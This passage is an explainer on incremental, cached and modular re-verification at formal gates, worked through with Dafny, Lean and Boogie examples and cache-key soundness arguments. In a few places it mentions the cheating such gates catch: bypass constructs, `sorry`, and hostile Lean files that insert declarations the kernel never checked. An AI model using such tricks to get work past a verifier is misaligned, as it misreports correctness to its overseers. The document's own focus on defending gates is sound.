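# Incremental, cached and modular re-verification: how far it shortens the wait at a formal gate

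## What does a formal gate spend its time on?

A formal gate is an automatic check that accepts a program or proof only after a tool has verified it mathematically. Testing runs a program on some inputs, whereas a formal gate establishes that a stated property holds for all of them. A full check can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to hours, and the author has to wait for it again after each revision, even one that changes a single line in ten thousand. Incremental, cached and modular re-verification avoid repeating the parts of a check that a revision does not affect. These techniques matter more now that AI systems write much of the code and many of the proofs, because an AI system may resubmit its work many times an hour.

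*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate on code that a language model writes in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The gate accepts a file if the original specification is intact, the file contains no constructs that switch verification off, Dafny verifies it, and a second language model finds no other form of cheating. After a rejection, the first model reads the error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. On 250 competition problems, this loop got 56.4% of programs through verification, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Most of the success comes from revision, and the gate has to check every revision.

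The company Axiom Math runs a service that checks mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a machine can check. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's strict check. The client sends a candidate proof and, separately, the theorem it should prove. Even if the candidate compiles, the service rejects it if it contains `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, proves a different statement from the one requested, or uses a marker that lets code bypass Lean's checks.

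Dalrymple and Skalse (2024) proposed a wider version, in which a verifier checks an AI system's behaviour against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. A British research programme began with such "gatekeepers" in mind. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann now thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely, but still wants a propose-and-check loop fast enough for AI agents.

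### Two families of checker

The Dafny method below adds up the first `n` odd numbers in five executable lines. The other lines are for the verifier.

```
method SumOfOdds(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * k
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
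```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Together they form the method's contract. When the verifier checks code that calls `SumOfOdds`, it must prove that the argument is non-negative, and may then assume that the result is `n * n` without examining the method's body. The `invariant` lines state loop invariants, conditions that hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The verifier needs them because it cannot unroll a loop with an unknown number of passes.

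From all this Dafny derives proof obligations, each a logical statement that must be proved for the method to pass:

- Before the loop, `n ≥ 0` must imply `0 ≤ 0 ≤ n` and `0 = 0 × 0`.
- For each pass, if the invariants hold and `k < n`, then `k + 1 ≤ n` and `total + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)²`.
- After the loop, `k ≤ n`, `k ≥ n` and `total = k²` must imply `total = n²`.

There is also an obligation to show that the loop ends, which it does because `n − k` shrinks.

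Dafny hands such obligations to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether a formula about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes the steps. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which computes the weakest precondition *wp(s, Q)*, the least demanding condition under which the code *s* ends in a state satisfying the postcondition *Q*. If the stated precondition is *P*, the formula to prove is *P ⟹ wp(s, Q)*. The solver, usually Microsoft's Z3, looks for a counterexample, meaning values that make the negation of this formula true. If it establishes that there are none, the code passes. By default, Dafny sends all the obligations of one definition to the solver as a single batch, according to its documentation. Verus does much the same for Rust, and SPARK for Ada. AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance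 and Maturity* describes how SPARK uses another intermediate tool, Why3, to reach solvers such as Z3 and cvc5.

In the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), the user writes a proof, often in shorthand. For example, "by `omega`" tells Lean to run a procedure for linear arithmetic. Such procedures are called *tactics*. Elaboration runs the tactics and fills in omitted arguments to turn the source into a full proof term, which a small program called the kernel then checks. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) defines this family of proof assistants by the requirement that they produce proof objects a small kernel can verify. Lean's elaborator must submit every new declaration to the kernel, according to the Brown CS 1715 course notes. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste time or lose a proof, but it shouldn't get a false theorem accepted.

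SMT-based verifiers normally have no equivalent backstop. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024), in *Verus*, say that anyone relying on a Verus verdict must trust the verifier and the solver as well as the specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that poses the same algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, treats this as the trade-off for automation. The models it tested did best in Dafny, where each verdict depends on a large body of trusted code.

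### The parts of the wait

Time-to-verdict runs from submitting an output to receiving accept or reject. It splits roughly like this:

```
time-to-verdict = queueing + start-up + generating obligations
                + solving or elaborating + kernel check + acceptance check
```

| Part | With an SMT solver | With a proof assistant | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | waiting for a free worker | the same | nothing directly; shorter checks free workers sooner |
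| Start-up | starting the verifier and solver | starting the assistant, loading compiled libraries | warm sessions |
| Generating obligations | translating code and contracts into formulas | mostly part of elaboration | modular checking, diff-scoped analysis |
| Solving or elaborating | the solver's search | filling in terms, running tactics | all five techniques, in different ways |
| Kernel check | none | checking the proof terms | stored verdicts |
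| Acceptance check | specification intact, no bypasses | right statement, permitted axioms, sometimes a full re-check | little, if the gate insists on a clean check |

Modular checking takes one function or file at a time and relies on contracts for the rest, so a change inside one body creates work only there. A stored verdict lets the checker skip an obligation if nothing the verdict depended on has changed. For obligations that did change, solver reuse carries over what the solver worked out on an earlier query. A warm session avoids a cold start by keeping the checker running with its libraries loaded, and some sessions also keep partly elaborated proofs. Diff-scoped analysis covers only the changed code and what the change can affect.

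The sum is a simplification, since stages can overlap. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) describes Lean elaborating proofs and running the kernel in parallel. It reports a build of all of Mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean, in 9 minutes 30 seconds at 2300% CPU, which is about 23 busy cores, or about three and a half core-hours of work. Even so, a technique that removes one part of the sum completely saves at most the time that part takes. The possible saving therefore depends on where the time goes, which differs from gate to gate.

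**Start-up** can take up most of the time when proofs are short. On 5,000 competition-maths proofs, Xin and colleagues measured a median of 5.14 seconds with a fresh Lean process for each proof and 1.05 seconds with Mathlib already loaded, so about four fifths of the wait with a fresh process was avoidable. *Keep the Proof State Live* (Shen and Shi, 2026) reports around 60 seconds for library loading alone, and another 18 to 735 seconds to re-elaborate a theorem up to the point of interest. Several of those figures are estimates, and the machine was a laptop with 8 GB of memory, on which each Lean process needed about 3 GB. Memory shortage probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. *VERITAS* (2026) avoids repeated loading without a warm session by packing several candidate proofs into one file, so that Lean loads the library once for all of them. SMT-based tools also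 take time to start. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) sets a time limit of 30 seconds for Dafny but 90 for Nagini, a verifier for Python, because Nagini has to start a Java virtual machine and translate the program through a further layer.

**Generating obligations** affects the total time mainly through its effect on the next stage. Lattuada and colleagues attribute much of Verus's speed to its queries, which are orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier tools, partly because Verus leaves out definitions that the module being checked cannot reach. They report verification 3 to 61 times faster than the state of the art.

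SMT-based checks of hard code spend their time on **solving**, and that time is often spread very unevenly. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) compares checking successive versions of a program from scratch with checking them incrementally. In one of its programs, solving took most of the time because the formulas contained non-linear operators, such as multiplication of two variables, and a single function accounted for most of the solving time. A revision that did not affect this function was extremely quick to re-check. The average speed-up for such a program is therefore a poor guide to how long the next revision will take.

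In Lean, the corresponding cost is **elaboration**. Lean FRO (2024), the organisation that develops Lean, attributed 45% of Mathlib's build time to typeclass inference, the automatic search for the algebraic structure behind a symbol such as `+`, and only about 4% to the **kernel**. Lean has changed a lot since, so the exact shares are out of date, but they suggest that avoiding elaboration saves far more time than avoiding kernel checks. The kernel takes significant time when a gate requires it to re-check everything from scratch. Lean's *Checker "official"* page lists the standard kernel's run times as 33.7 minutes for all of Mathlib and 66.9 seconds for Lean's core `Init` library.

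How much of this a gate must repeat depends on the **acceptance check**. Axiom Math's strict check assumes that every declaration reached Lean's environment through the kernel. SafeVerify and Comparator check the declarations again, because a hostile file can use Lean's programming features to insert a declaration that the kernel never saw. Xin and colleagues ran all three on the same 1,000 requests and found median times of 0.97 seconds for Axiom's check, 10.1 for SafeVerify and 95.7 for Comparator. With Comparator at the gate, reducing elaboration to zero would barely change the wait. The slower tools caught no false proof in that sample that Axiom's check had accepted, though the same paper shows how to construct one. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, still chose to re-check, and had the kernel replay a 725,186-line Lean library in a separate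 process after AI agents had spent fifteen days adding proofs about deployed Ethereum contracts to it.

### Latency, throughput and the slow tail

Latency is the time to one verdict, and throughput is the number of verdicts per unit of time. Adding machines raises throughput but doesn't shorten a check that already has a worker to itself. Overloading a machine raises latency without raising throughput. When Xin and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous requests on an eight-core machine from 8 to 16, throughput stayed at 2.09 verdicts per second, while the median wait rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds, entirely because of contention for the cores.

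Which of the two matters depends on how the verdicts are used. During training, a model produces a large batch of candidates, and nobody needs any particular verdict at once. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the verifier runs while the model is still generating, and lowering the verifier's time limit did not shorten a training step. An agent repairing one program can't overlap generation and verification if each attempt depends on the error messages from the last one. If each verdict takes 30 seconds, the agent waits ten minutes over 20 attempts.

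Median latency can also greatly understate the wait. With one request at a time, the Axiom Math service had a median latency of 0.96 seconds but a throughput of only 0.29 verdicts per second, which implies an average of about 3.4 seconds. A minority of slow proofs took up most of the machine's time, and one request in ten needed more than 5.7 seconds. If these slow cases occurred independently, an agent making 20 submissions would meet at least one about 88% of the time. In practice they probably cluster, since successive attempts at a hard theorem tend to be slow for the same reason. Slow proofs also limit batches. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), going from 32 to 64 Lean workers raised throughput by 15%, and going from 64 to 96 added less than 1%, which is consistent with batches waiting for their slowest proofs. A cache that makes the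 easy checks instant would improve the median but might not reduce the delays caused by slow proofs.

A slow SMT query can change the gate's verdict, because a gate with a time limit normally treats a timeout as a rejection. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) studied versions of the same source code that have the same meaning but make the solver take much longer or time out. They found this effect in all three software domains they examined, and it was worse for queries that were slow on average.

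Such delays interrupt engineers' work and, as Evans and colleagues note, make people more likely to avoid verification. Teams can be tempted to skip other kinds of checks too. *Monitoring Continuous Integration Practices in Industry* (2025) describes a company where pressure to deliver fast led teams to postpone or ignore practices such as writing automated tests.

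## When may an old verdict be kept after a change?

A gate may keep an old verdict if everything the verdict depends on is unchanged, but identifying those dependencies is difficult. Missing one can lead the gate to accept a program that no longer meets its specification, while including too many causes unnecessary rechecks.

The Dafny program below has four functions that share a predicate, a named condition that is true or false of its argument. The listing omits the function bodies, and `|s|` is the length of the list `s`.

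```
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>)
{ forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j] }

method Insert(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(s)
  ensures Sorted(r) && |r| == |s| + 1

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)          // calls Insert
  ensures Sorted(r) && |r| == |s|

method Find(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (found: bool)  // binary search
  requires Sorted(s)
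  ensures found <==> x in s

method Search(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (found: bool)

// calls Sort, then Find
```

`Sort` starts from an empty list and inserts the elements of `s` one at a time. `Search` has no postcondition on its result, but the verifier still has to show that the list `Search` passes to `Find` is sorted.

### Dependencies and cache keys

A dependency graph has a node for each definition, contract and verdict, and an arrow from each node to the nodes it depends on. The verdict on `Sort` depends on the body of `Sort`, its contract and the contract of `Insert`. Both contracts mention `Sorted`, so the verdict also depends indirectly on the definition of `Sorted`.

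A cache key compresses all this into a short digest:

*key(x) = hash(content of x, keys of everything x depends on directly)*

The hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and two different inputs practically never produce the same string. Because each key is computed from the keys beneath it, a change anywhere below a node changes the node's key. For the example:

```
key(Sorted)          = hash(definition)
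key(Insert contract) = hash(contract, key(Sorted))
key(Sort contract)   = hash(contract, key(Sorted))
key(Find contract)   = hash(contract, key(Sorted))

key(Insert verdict)  = hash(body, key(Insert contract))
key(Sort verdict)    = hash(body, key(Sort contract), key(Insert contract))
key(Find verdict)    = hash(body, key(Find contract))
key(Search verdict)  = hash(body, key(Sort contract), key(Find contract))
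```

Only the key for the verdict on `Insert` includes the body of `Insert`. If each key instead covered the body of every function called, directly or indirectly, an edit to the body of `Insert` would also change the keys for `Sort` and `Search`. In a large program, editing a widely used utility function would then invalidate almost every verdict.

The body of `Insert` can safely be left out because the verdict on `Sort` is conditional: if `Insert` meets its contract, then `Sort` meets its own. This remains true however badly someone rewrites the body of `Insert`. The checksums in Boogie, Dafny's intermediate language, rely on the same separation of contract from body.

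### Why reuse is sound

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, turn the rule into a theorem. In their system an AI agent designs chips and the software for them in small steps, and a checker built on the solver Z3 has to prove that each step preserves the original computation. The agent revises its steps constantly, so the checker keeps its proofs in a dependency graph. After a change, it rechecks each altered node and everything built on it, however remotely, always taking a node after the nodes it relies on. The theorem has four conditions:

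- The graph has no cycles.
- The dependency information is complete.
- The checker rechecks every affected node against its revised statement and context.
- The checker accepts a node only if it has accepted everything the node relies on, apart from the root assumptions, which need no proof.

Every theorem that the checker keeps or newly accepts then has a valid derivation from the revised root assumptions.

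Ding and Shang's reason is that no proof can end up resting on itself or on a premise that still awaits rechecking. The full argument is by induction. Because the graph has no cycles, we can order its nodes so that each comes after its premises. Take any accepted node and suppose that all its premises already have valid derivations. If the change affected the node, the checker has just found a proof of the revised statement from those premises. If it did not, neither the node nor anything it relies on has changed, so the old proof is still a correct step from the same premises. Either way, adding this step to the derivations of the premises gives a derivation of the node. The argument uses all four conditions, and reuse can go wrong if any one of them is missing.

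Keeping old verdicts can let a circular proof through. Suppose lemma P has its own proof, and lemma Q follows from P. The author then replaces the proof of P with an appeal to Q. The statement of P has not changed, so the checker keeps its verdict on Q. It rechecks P and accepts it because it follows from Q. Each step is fine on its own, but the two lemmas now depend on each other and neither is proved. A verifier can safely let a recursive function assume its own contract at the inner call, because this is ordinary induction as long as the recursion is also shown to end.

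**Missing dependencies.** Suppose a proof that an array index stays in bounds relies on a buffer having 64 entries, a number set in a settings file that the tool does not track. If someone changes it to 32, the cache keys stay the same and the gate keeps accepting a program that now reads past the end of the buffer. Build systems, which recompile programs after edits, have long had this problem. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) gives the example of a compilation step that lists its source file as a dependency but not the compiler version. The paper adds that sharing a cache makes such omissions more serious. Without sharing, each user builds every output at least once, but a shared system may build it only once ever and give everyone the same wrong result.

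**Stale contracts.** If a checker started verifying `Sort` before reading the new contract for `Insert`, it could prove `Sort` correct using an old guarantee that the new contract omits.

**Unaccepted premises.** The verdict on `Search` assumes that `Sort` meets its contract. A gate that checked only `Search` could accept it even if `Sort` had failed or timed out.

Reuse is as sound on a graph with large nodes as on one with small nodes, but it can save almost no time. Ding and Shang first measured the savings on a matrix multiplication that they refined in five steps, each of which left the earlier ones unchanged. By the fifth step, reuse had cut the solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times faster. At the first step, there was nothing to reuse, and the bookkeeping made checking slightly slower. They then replayed seven real edits by an AI agent. Keeping the unchanged nodes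 made checking only 1.02 times faster, because the edits invalidated a large node that held much of the work. Reusing individual solver queries inside such nodes raised the speedup to 1.25 times.

### Early cutoff

The recursive key can change even when an edit has no effect on any proof. Adding a comment to `Sorted`, for example, changes its text and therefore every key above it.

Build systems such as Shake and Bazel avoid this kind of waste with *early cutoff*. If a recomputed part gives the same result as before, the parts that depend on it need no work. Mokhov and his co-authors give the example of a programmer who adds a comment to a source file. The build system recompiles the file, but the resulting object file is identical to the old one, so the system does not link the program again.

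Early cutoff needs a different key, one built from the *results* of the direct dependencies:

*key(x) = hash(content of x, hashes of the results of what x depends on directly)*

With this key, the system must bring the dependencies of *x* up to date before it can tell whether *x* needs work. The recursive key avoids this wait, because the system can compute it from the source files alone and look up the answer at once. But as Mokhov and colleagues point out, keys built only from the original inputs are safe only if every task is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result.

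In an SMT-based verifier, the natural place for early cutoff is between generating the obligations and solving them. The query reuse that raised Ding and Shang's figure to 1.25 works this way. Their checker regenerates the obligations of a changed program and, where a formula and its context match a query the solver proved earlier, reuses the proof. The checker still has to generate the obligations, but it avoids the solver's search.

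When contracts apply, they let a verifier keep old verdicts sooner than early cutoff would. With early cutoff, a build system must finish recompiling a file before it can detect that the result is the same. A verifier can check immediately that the contract of `Insert` is unchanged, so it can keep the verdict on `Sort` while it is still rechecking `Insert`. Lean's separation of a file's public data from its private data has a similar aim.

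The number of old results the cache holds also matters. Mokhov and colleagues note that a system with only one record per item has to redo the work when the inputs change and then change back. A system that keeps the full history would find the earlier record. A full history should therefore suit an AI agent that tries an edit, sees it fail and undoes it.

### What a complete key contains

Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha (2026), in *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization*, describe a cache whose keys show how much a verdict can depend on. Their tool, ODeSSy, is an optional stage for compilers built on the LLVM framework. It isn't a program verifier in the usual sense. It uses Z3 to prove that certain safety checks, such as the test that an array index is in bounds, can never fail, and then removes them to make the program faster. A wrong verdict would remove a check that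 the program needs, so the keys have to be as careful as those of a gate. ODeSSy stores its decisions function by function, under a hash of the following:

| Part of the key | What ODeSSy includes | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The function | its code in normalised form, with numbers for names and without debugging information | renaming a variable should not force a new check |
| Its surroundings | declarations and attributes of the functions it calls, the global variables it refers to, the data layout and the target machine | a proof may use, for example, the declared range of a callee's result |
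| Configuration | all parameters that can change a decision | other settings may allow or forbid a proof |
| Tools | the versions of ODeSSy, LLVM and Z3 | a new version may correct a mistake in an old one |

The bodies of the called functions are absent, just as the body of `Insert` is absent from the key for `Sort`. In a program verifier, contracts replace the declarations, and the key must also include the predicates, axioms and library definitions that the contracts mention.

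To test the cache, Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha replayed the last 30 source changes to two compression libraries, zlib and zstd. For zlib, ODeSSy's median time per change fell from 330 seconds to 23 when the edit touched functions with safety checks, and to 7 when it did not. For zstd, it fell from 80 seconds to about 6 and 5, respectively. The cache saved much less time when the edit changed functions that were slow to verify. In zlib's `inflate` module, where the changed functions were the slow ones, verification took 21.4 seconds with the cache and 21.2 without.

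A key can also contain too much. Mokhov and colleagues describe two users who install the same compiler in different directories. If the build system records the path, the two users cannot share results. They also doubt that any system captures every dependency, down to the processor model and its microcode.

Cache keys have to include tool versions, but a new version then changes every key at once, so none of the old results can be reused. The build of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, has a milder form of this problem. A full build takes about an hour on Windows. With a shared cache, it takes three minutes if the latest change leaves the compiler's binaries unchanged, for example because it only modifies tests. But the build first produces an intermediate compiler and then uses it for the later stages, so if a change affects that compiler, the cache is of little use for those stages.

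Even a complete key only shows that a stored verdict belongs to the question. It does not rule out a faulty or tampered cache.

### Proofs last, timeouts do not

If a solver has correctly proved that no values make a formula true, that result holds on every machine and under every time limit. A timeout may not recur on another run, because it depends on the time limit, the speed of the machine, the solver's random choices and whatever else was running. A cache key could include the time limit, but it can't usefully include how busy the processor was.

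Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha saw this in their replay, when one change to zlib's `deflate` module altered five functions. With the cache, ODeSSy solved only those five, and one query succeeded after 9.9 seconds, just under the 10-second limit. Without the cache, all 19 functions in the module competed for the processor, and the same query timed out. From then on, the cached version had one fewer safety check than the uncached one. Both versions were correct, because the proof was valid regardless of which run found it.

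A gate needs a stricter standard for reusing stored results than the usual one for build systems. For tasks that can give different results on different runs, Mokhov and colleagues count a stored result as correct if a fresh run could have produced it. That standard allows a stored timeout, so one unlucky run could permanently reject a program that may be correct. Reusing a stored proof does no harm, even if a fresh run might time out. Ding and Shang's checker never treats an unresolved result as a proof, but a gate must also avoid treating it as a refutation.

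Timeouts are also the slowest results to obtain again. In ODeSSy's benchmarks, half of all successful proofs took under 8 milliseconds, while the 39 of 5,056 queries that reached the time limit used about 390 seconds of solver time in total. A reasonable compromise is to store a timeout, along with its time limit, as a hint rather than a verdict. The gate can then try that obligation last or give it a longer limit.

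### Four edits to one program

The table shows the effects of four edits, each made to the original sorting program. A plain cache compares keys and rechecks whatever has a new one. The third column lists the verdicts that each edit could overturn.

| Edit | A plain cache rechecks | Verdicts at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New body for `Insert` | `Insert` | `Insert` | accepted if `Insert` passes |
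| Stronger postcondition for `Insert` | `Insert`, `Sort` | `Insert` | accepted if both pass |
| Weaker postcondition for `Insert` | `Insert`, `Sort` | `Sort` | rejected: `Sort` fails |
| `Sorted` requires `<` instead of `<=` | all four | `Insert`, `Sort` | rejected: `Insert` fails |

**The body edit** changes one key. The gate rechecks `Insert` against its old contract and keeps the other three verdicts.

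**The stronger postcondition** adds a promise that the result contains exactly the old elements and `x`:

```
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s) + multiset{x}
```

`Insert` needs a new check because nobody has yet shown that its body meets this guarantee. The key for `Sort` also changes, since it includes the contract of `Insert`. The old verdict on `Sort` is still logically valid, though, because its proof used the old guarantees, which are still in the contract of `Insert`. `Search` relies only on the contracts of `Sort` and `Find`, so its key stays the same.

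A more precise gate could prove once that the new postcondition implies the old one, and then keep the verdicts on all callers. The implication is obvious when the edit only adds a guarantee, as it does here. Keeping the verdicts saves time and avoids some needless failures. An extra fact can change the solver's search, so a recheck of `Sort` might time out even though its old proof is still valid. The drawback is that the gate now relies on the code that compares contracts, and it is easy to get the direction of the comparison wrong. The direction is reversed for a precondition, where callers are safe if the old precondition implies the new one.

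**The weaker postcondition** drops `|r| == |s| + 1`. The old verdict on `Insert` still holds, because a body that satisfies the stronger postcondition also satisfies the weaker one, but a plain cache rechecks it anyway. `Sort` now fails because the verifier can no longer prove that its result is as long as its input. The verdict on `Search` is still true as a conditional statement, so it can be kept, but the gate must reject the program because `Sort` has failed. If the author then restores the dropped clause, every cache key returns to its earlier value, and a cache with the full history has nothing to recheck.

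**The changed predicate** makes `Sorted` mean strictly increasing. Every contract that mentions `Sorted` gets a new key, so all four verdicts get new keys too. `Insert` fails because inserting a number that the list already contains puts two equal numbers side by side. `Sort` passes, but only because its check assumes that `Insert` meets its contract.

The other two rechecks are unnecessary. `Find` now receives only strictly increasing lists, all of which also met the old definition, so its old proof still covers them. Ding and Shang prove that soundness carries over when the new constraints imply the old ones and nothing else has changed. The proof of `Search` doesn't use the definition of `Sorted`. `Search` takes a list that `Sort` guarantees is sorted and passes it to `Find`, which requires a sorted list, so the proof holds however `Sorted` is defined. A cache that recorded which definitions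 each proof had used would leave `Sorted` out of the key for `Search`. Ding and Shang's checker similarly divides constraints into named groups, so that each lemma depends only on the groups it uses.

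## What does checking one function at a time save?

In modular verification, a caller's proof can use a function's contract but not its body. If an edit changes only the body of one function, only that function needs a new proof, however many others call it.

*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a small C program in which `reverse` reverses an array by calling `swap` in a loop. The contract of `swap` requires both array positions to be valid memory and guarantees that their values are exchanged. It also has a *frame condition*, which guarantees that nothing else in memory changes. Without it, the verifier would have to allow for `swap` overwriting the rest of the array, and could not prove that `reverse` works.

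We can estimate the saving from the time *tᵢ* that each function *i* takes to verify. After a change to the body of function *i*:

*speed-up = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / tᵢ*

In a program with 100 equally slow functions, rechecking only the edited one would cut the work by a factor of 100. But real functions differ a lot, and authors probably spend most of their revisions on the hard ones, where *tᵢ* is large and the gain is smaller. If the edit changes the function's contract, the callers' times are added to the denominator. The formula also measures processor time rather than waiting time. With a free core for every function, a full check takes only as long as the slowest function, so an author who is editing that function saves no waiting time.

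### How Boogie decides what to recheck

Leino and Wüstholz built the best-documented cache of this kind into Boogie for Dafny's editor and described it in *Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results* (2015). The editor runs the verifier in the background while the user types. Each version of the program that the editor sends is a *snapshot*, which Boogie compares with stored results from earlier snapshots.

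Dafny translates a method into several Boogie parts. A declaration holds the contract, one implementation checks the body against it, and another checks that the contract makes sense, for example that it never reads past the end of an array. Dafny gives every part an *entity checksum*, a hash of the corresponding piece of the parsed program, so comments and spacing do not affect it. Boogie combines this with the checksums of whatever the part directly depends on to get a *dependency checksum*, which works like the recursive cache key described earlier. As with `Insert` and `Sort`, changing a method's contract changes its callers' dependency checksums, but changing its body does not.

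The checksums also decide the order of work:

| What Boogie finds for an implementation | Priority | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| both checksums match the stored ones | highest | the edit did not affect it, so a lookup is enough |
| no stored entry | high | the user has just added it |
| a different entity checksum | medium | the user has edited it |
| only the dependency checksum differs | low | something it relies on has changed |

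Boogie checks the edited function first and its callers last, which gives a person quick feedback on the code they are editing. The order doesn't change how long a gate takes to accept, because the gate has to finish every check first. It can speed up rejection if the gate stops at the first failure and that failure is in the edited function. When the author weakens a contract, however, the failure is in a caller, which Boogie checks last.

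### Reusing part of a function

With per-function caching, changing one line of a long method discards everything the verifier had proved about that method. Leino and Wüstholz therefore added a finer cache that stores a result for each check.

Boogie first simplifies the body. It cuts each loop open at its invariant, turns the preconditions into assumptions at the start, and the postconditions into assertions at the end. After that, only assertions and calls need checking. Boogie gives each statement a *statement checksum*, which covers the statement's text and the checksums of all the statements that can run before it. The checksum also covers the definition of any function the statement uses in an expression.

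The procedure below is a simplified variant of their example, an unfinished attempt to compute the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers:

```
procedure gcd(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int)
  requires 0 < x && 0 < y;
  ensures 0 <= r;
{
  if (x < y) {
    call r := gcd(x, y - x);    // check 1: precondition of the call
    assert 1 <= r;              // check 2
  } else if (y < x) {
    call r := gcd(x - y, y);    // check 3: precondition of the call
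  }
  assert 0 < x + y;             // check 4
}                               // check 5: postcondition
```

On the first run, checks 1, 3 and 4 succeed. Check 2 fails because the contract allows the inner call to return 0. Check 5 fails because `r` can have any value when `x` equals `y`.

The author fixes check 5 by adding `else { r := x; }`. No path leads through the new line to checks 1, 2 or 3, so their statement checksums stay the same. Boogie skips the two that succeeded and immediately repeats the error for check 2. A gate could reject the program at this point without calling the solver. Checks 4 and 5 come after the new line and get new checksums, and the solver now proves both. Rechecking check 4 was unnecessary, since `0 < x + y` doesn't depend on `r`. Boogie could have avoided it by working out which statements affect which checks, but Leino and Wüstholz chose the cruder rule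 to keep the overhead small.

**Changing the contract.** To fix check 2, the author strengthens the postcondition to `1 <= r`. Because `gcd` calls itself, both calls inside it now have a changed contract, while the stored results rest on the old guarantee, `0 <= r`. Boogie keeps track of whether the old guarantee still holds by adding an *assumption variable* for each call. Roughly, the solver receives this body:

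```
a0 := true;  a1 := true;
if (x < y) {
  assume 0 < x && 0 < y - x;      // check 1, proved earlier
  call r := gcd(x, y - x);        // now guarantees 1 <= r
  a0 := a0 && (0 <= r);           // does the old guarantee hold?
  assert 1 <= r;                  // check 2, still to prove
} else if (y < x) {
  assume 0 < x - y && 0 < y;      // check 3, proved earlier
  call r := gcd(x - y, y);
  a1 := a1 && (0 <= r);
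} else {
  r := x;
}
assume (a0 && a1) ==> 0 < x + y;  // check 4, partially verified
assert 0 < x + y;
assert 1 <= r;                    // new postcondition, to prove
```

The variable `a0` becomes false only if the first call returns a value that the old contract ruled out. As long as `a0` and `a1` are both true, the solver can treat check 4 as proved. Leino and Wüstholz call such a check *partially verified*. Here the new postcondition implies the old one, so both variables stay true and check 4 needs no further work. The solver has to prove only check 2 and the new postcondition, and it proves both.

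If the author had weakened the postcondition instead, `a0` might be false in some cases, and the solver would examine check 4 only for those. Boogie doesn't need a separate test of which contract is stronger, because the solver checks this at each call. It can keep an old result even under a weaker contract if the values at that call exclude the new possibilities.

Boogie sometimes falls back on a full check. If the old contract used a predicate whose definition has since changed, as with `Sorted` in the sorting program, Boogie cannot easily express the old guarantee. It then sets the assumption variable to false, and the solver has to check everything after the call again. Boogie also doesn't use the finer cache for an implementation whose previous run reached the limit on reported errors, because the absence of an error may only mean that the verifier never got to that check.

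### Eight recorded sessions

To evaluate both caches, Leino and Wüstholz recorded eight sessions of expert users doing their normal work in the Dafny editor, on programs of several hundred lines. The longest contained 255 snapshots. When they replayed the sessions, per-function caching alone cut the verifier's running time by more than a factor of ten in many of them. In the session they describe in detail, most snapshots required new proofs for just two implementations, both from a single Dafny method. Caching improved responsiveness more than running several solvers in parallel.

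The finer cache reduced running time by a further 17% on average and 42% in the best session. It helped most when an edit had wide effects. In one snapshot, the user had changed a Dafny function. Callers can see a function's definition, unlike a method's, so the change affected every direct and indirect caller. With per-function caching, the verifier took 28 seconds to check 11 implementations from scratch. The finer cache marked 400 of their 971 checks as fully verified and cut the time to 14 seconds. It also avoided a timeout in one of the implementations. At a gate, avoiding that timeout could have meant accepting the program instead of rejecting it.

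In session 7, by contrast, the finer cache marked many checks as verified but saved almost no time. A single check that it could not skip, perhaps the postcondition of the method being edited, seems to have taken most of the running time. Dafny's `{:isolate_assertions}` attribute can now help an author find such a check by sending each assertion to the solver separately and reporting the resources it uses. In the documentation's example, a conversion between integers and bit vectors uses about a third more solver resources than the next highest of the ten assertions, and its usage also varies most between runs.

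An early version of the finer cache also missed many results because a small edit to the source could change many of the names that Dafny's translation generates for auxiliary variables. The statements then had different text and different checksums, although their meaning was the same. Performance improved significantly once the translation took this into account.

I would not expect an AI agent to see the same tenfold gain automatically.

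The editor sent snapshots while people were typing, so consecutive versions often differed very little. An agent that rewrites three functions between submissions leaves fewer earlier verification results to reuse.

### Contracts matter more than program size

*Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* describes an incremental verifier for a subset of C. The verifier accepts programs with or without contracts, so the paper's results show how much the contracts contribute. It attaches verification results to the program's syntax tree. After an edit, it reparses only the changed fragment and updates the nodes between that fragment and the root. When a program calls a function that has a contract, the verifier uses the contract. Otherwise, it executes the function's body on symbolic values at every call.

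| Programs | Contracts | From scratch | Incremental | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single functions, 6–10 lines | yes | 61 ms | 52 ms | 1.2 |
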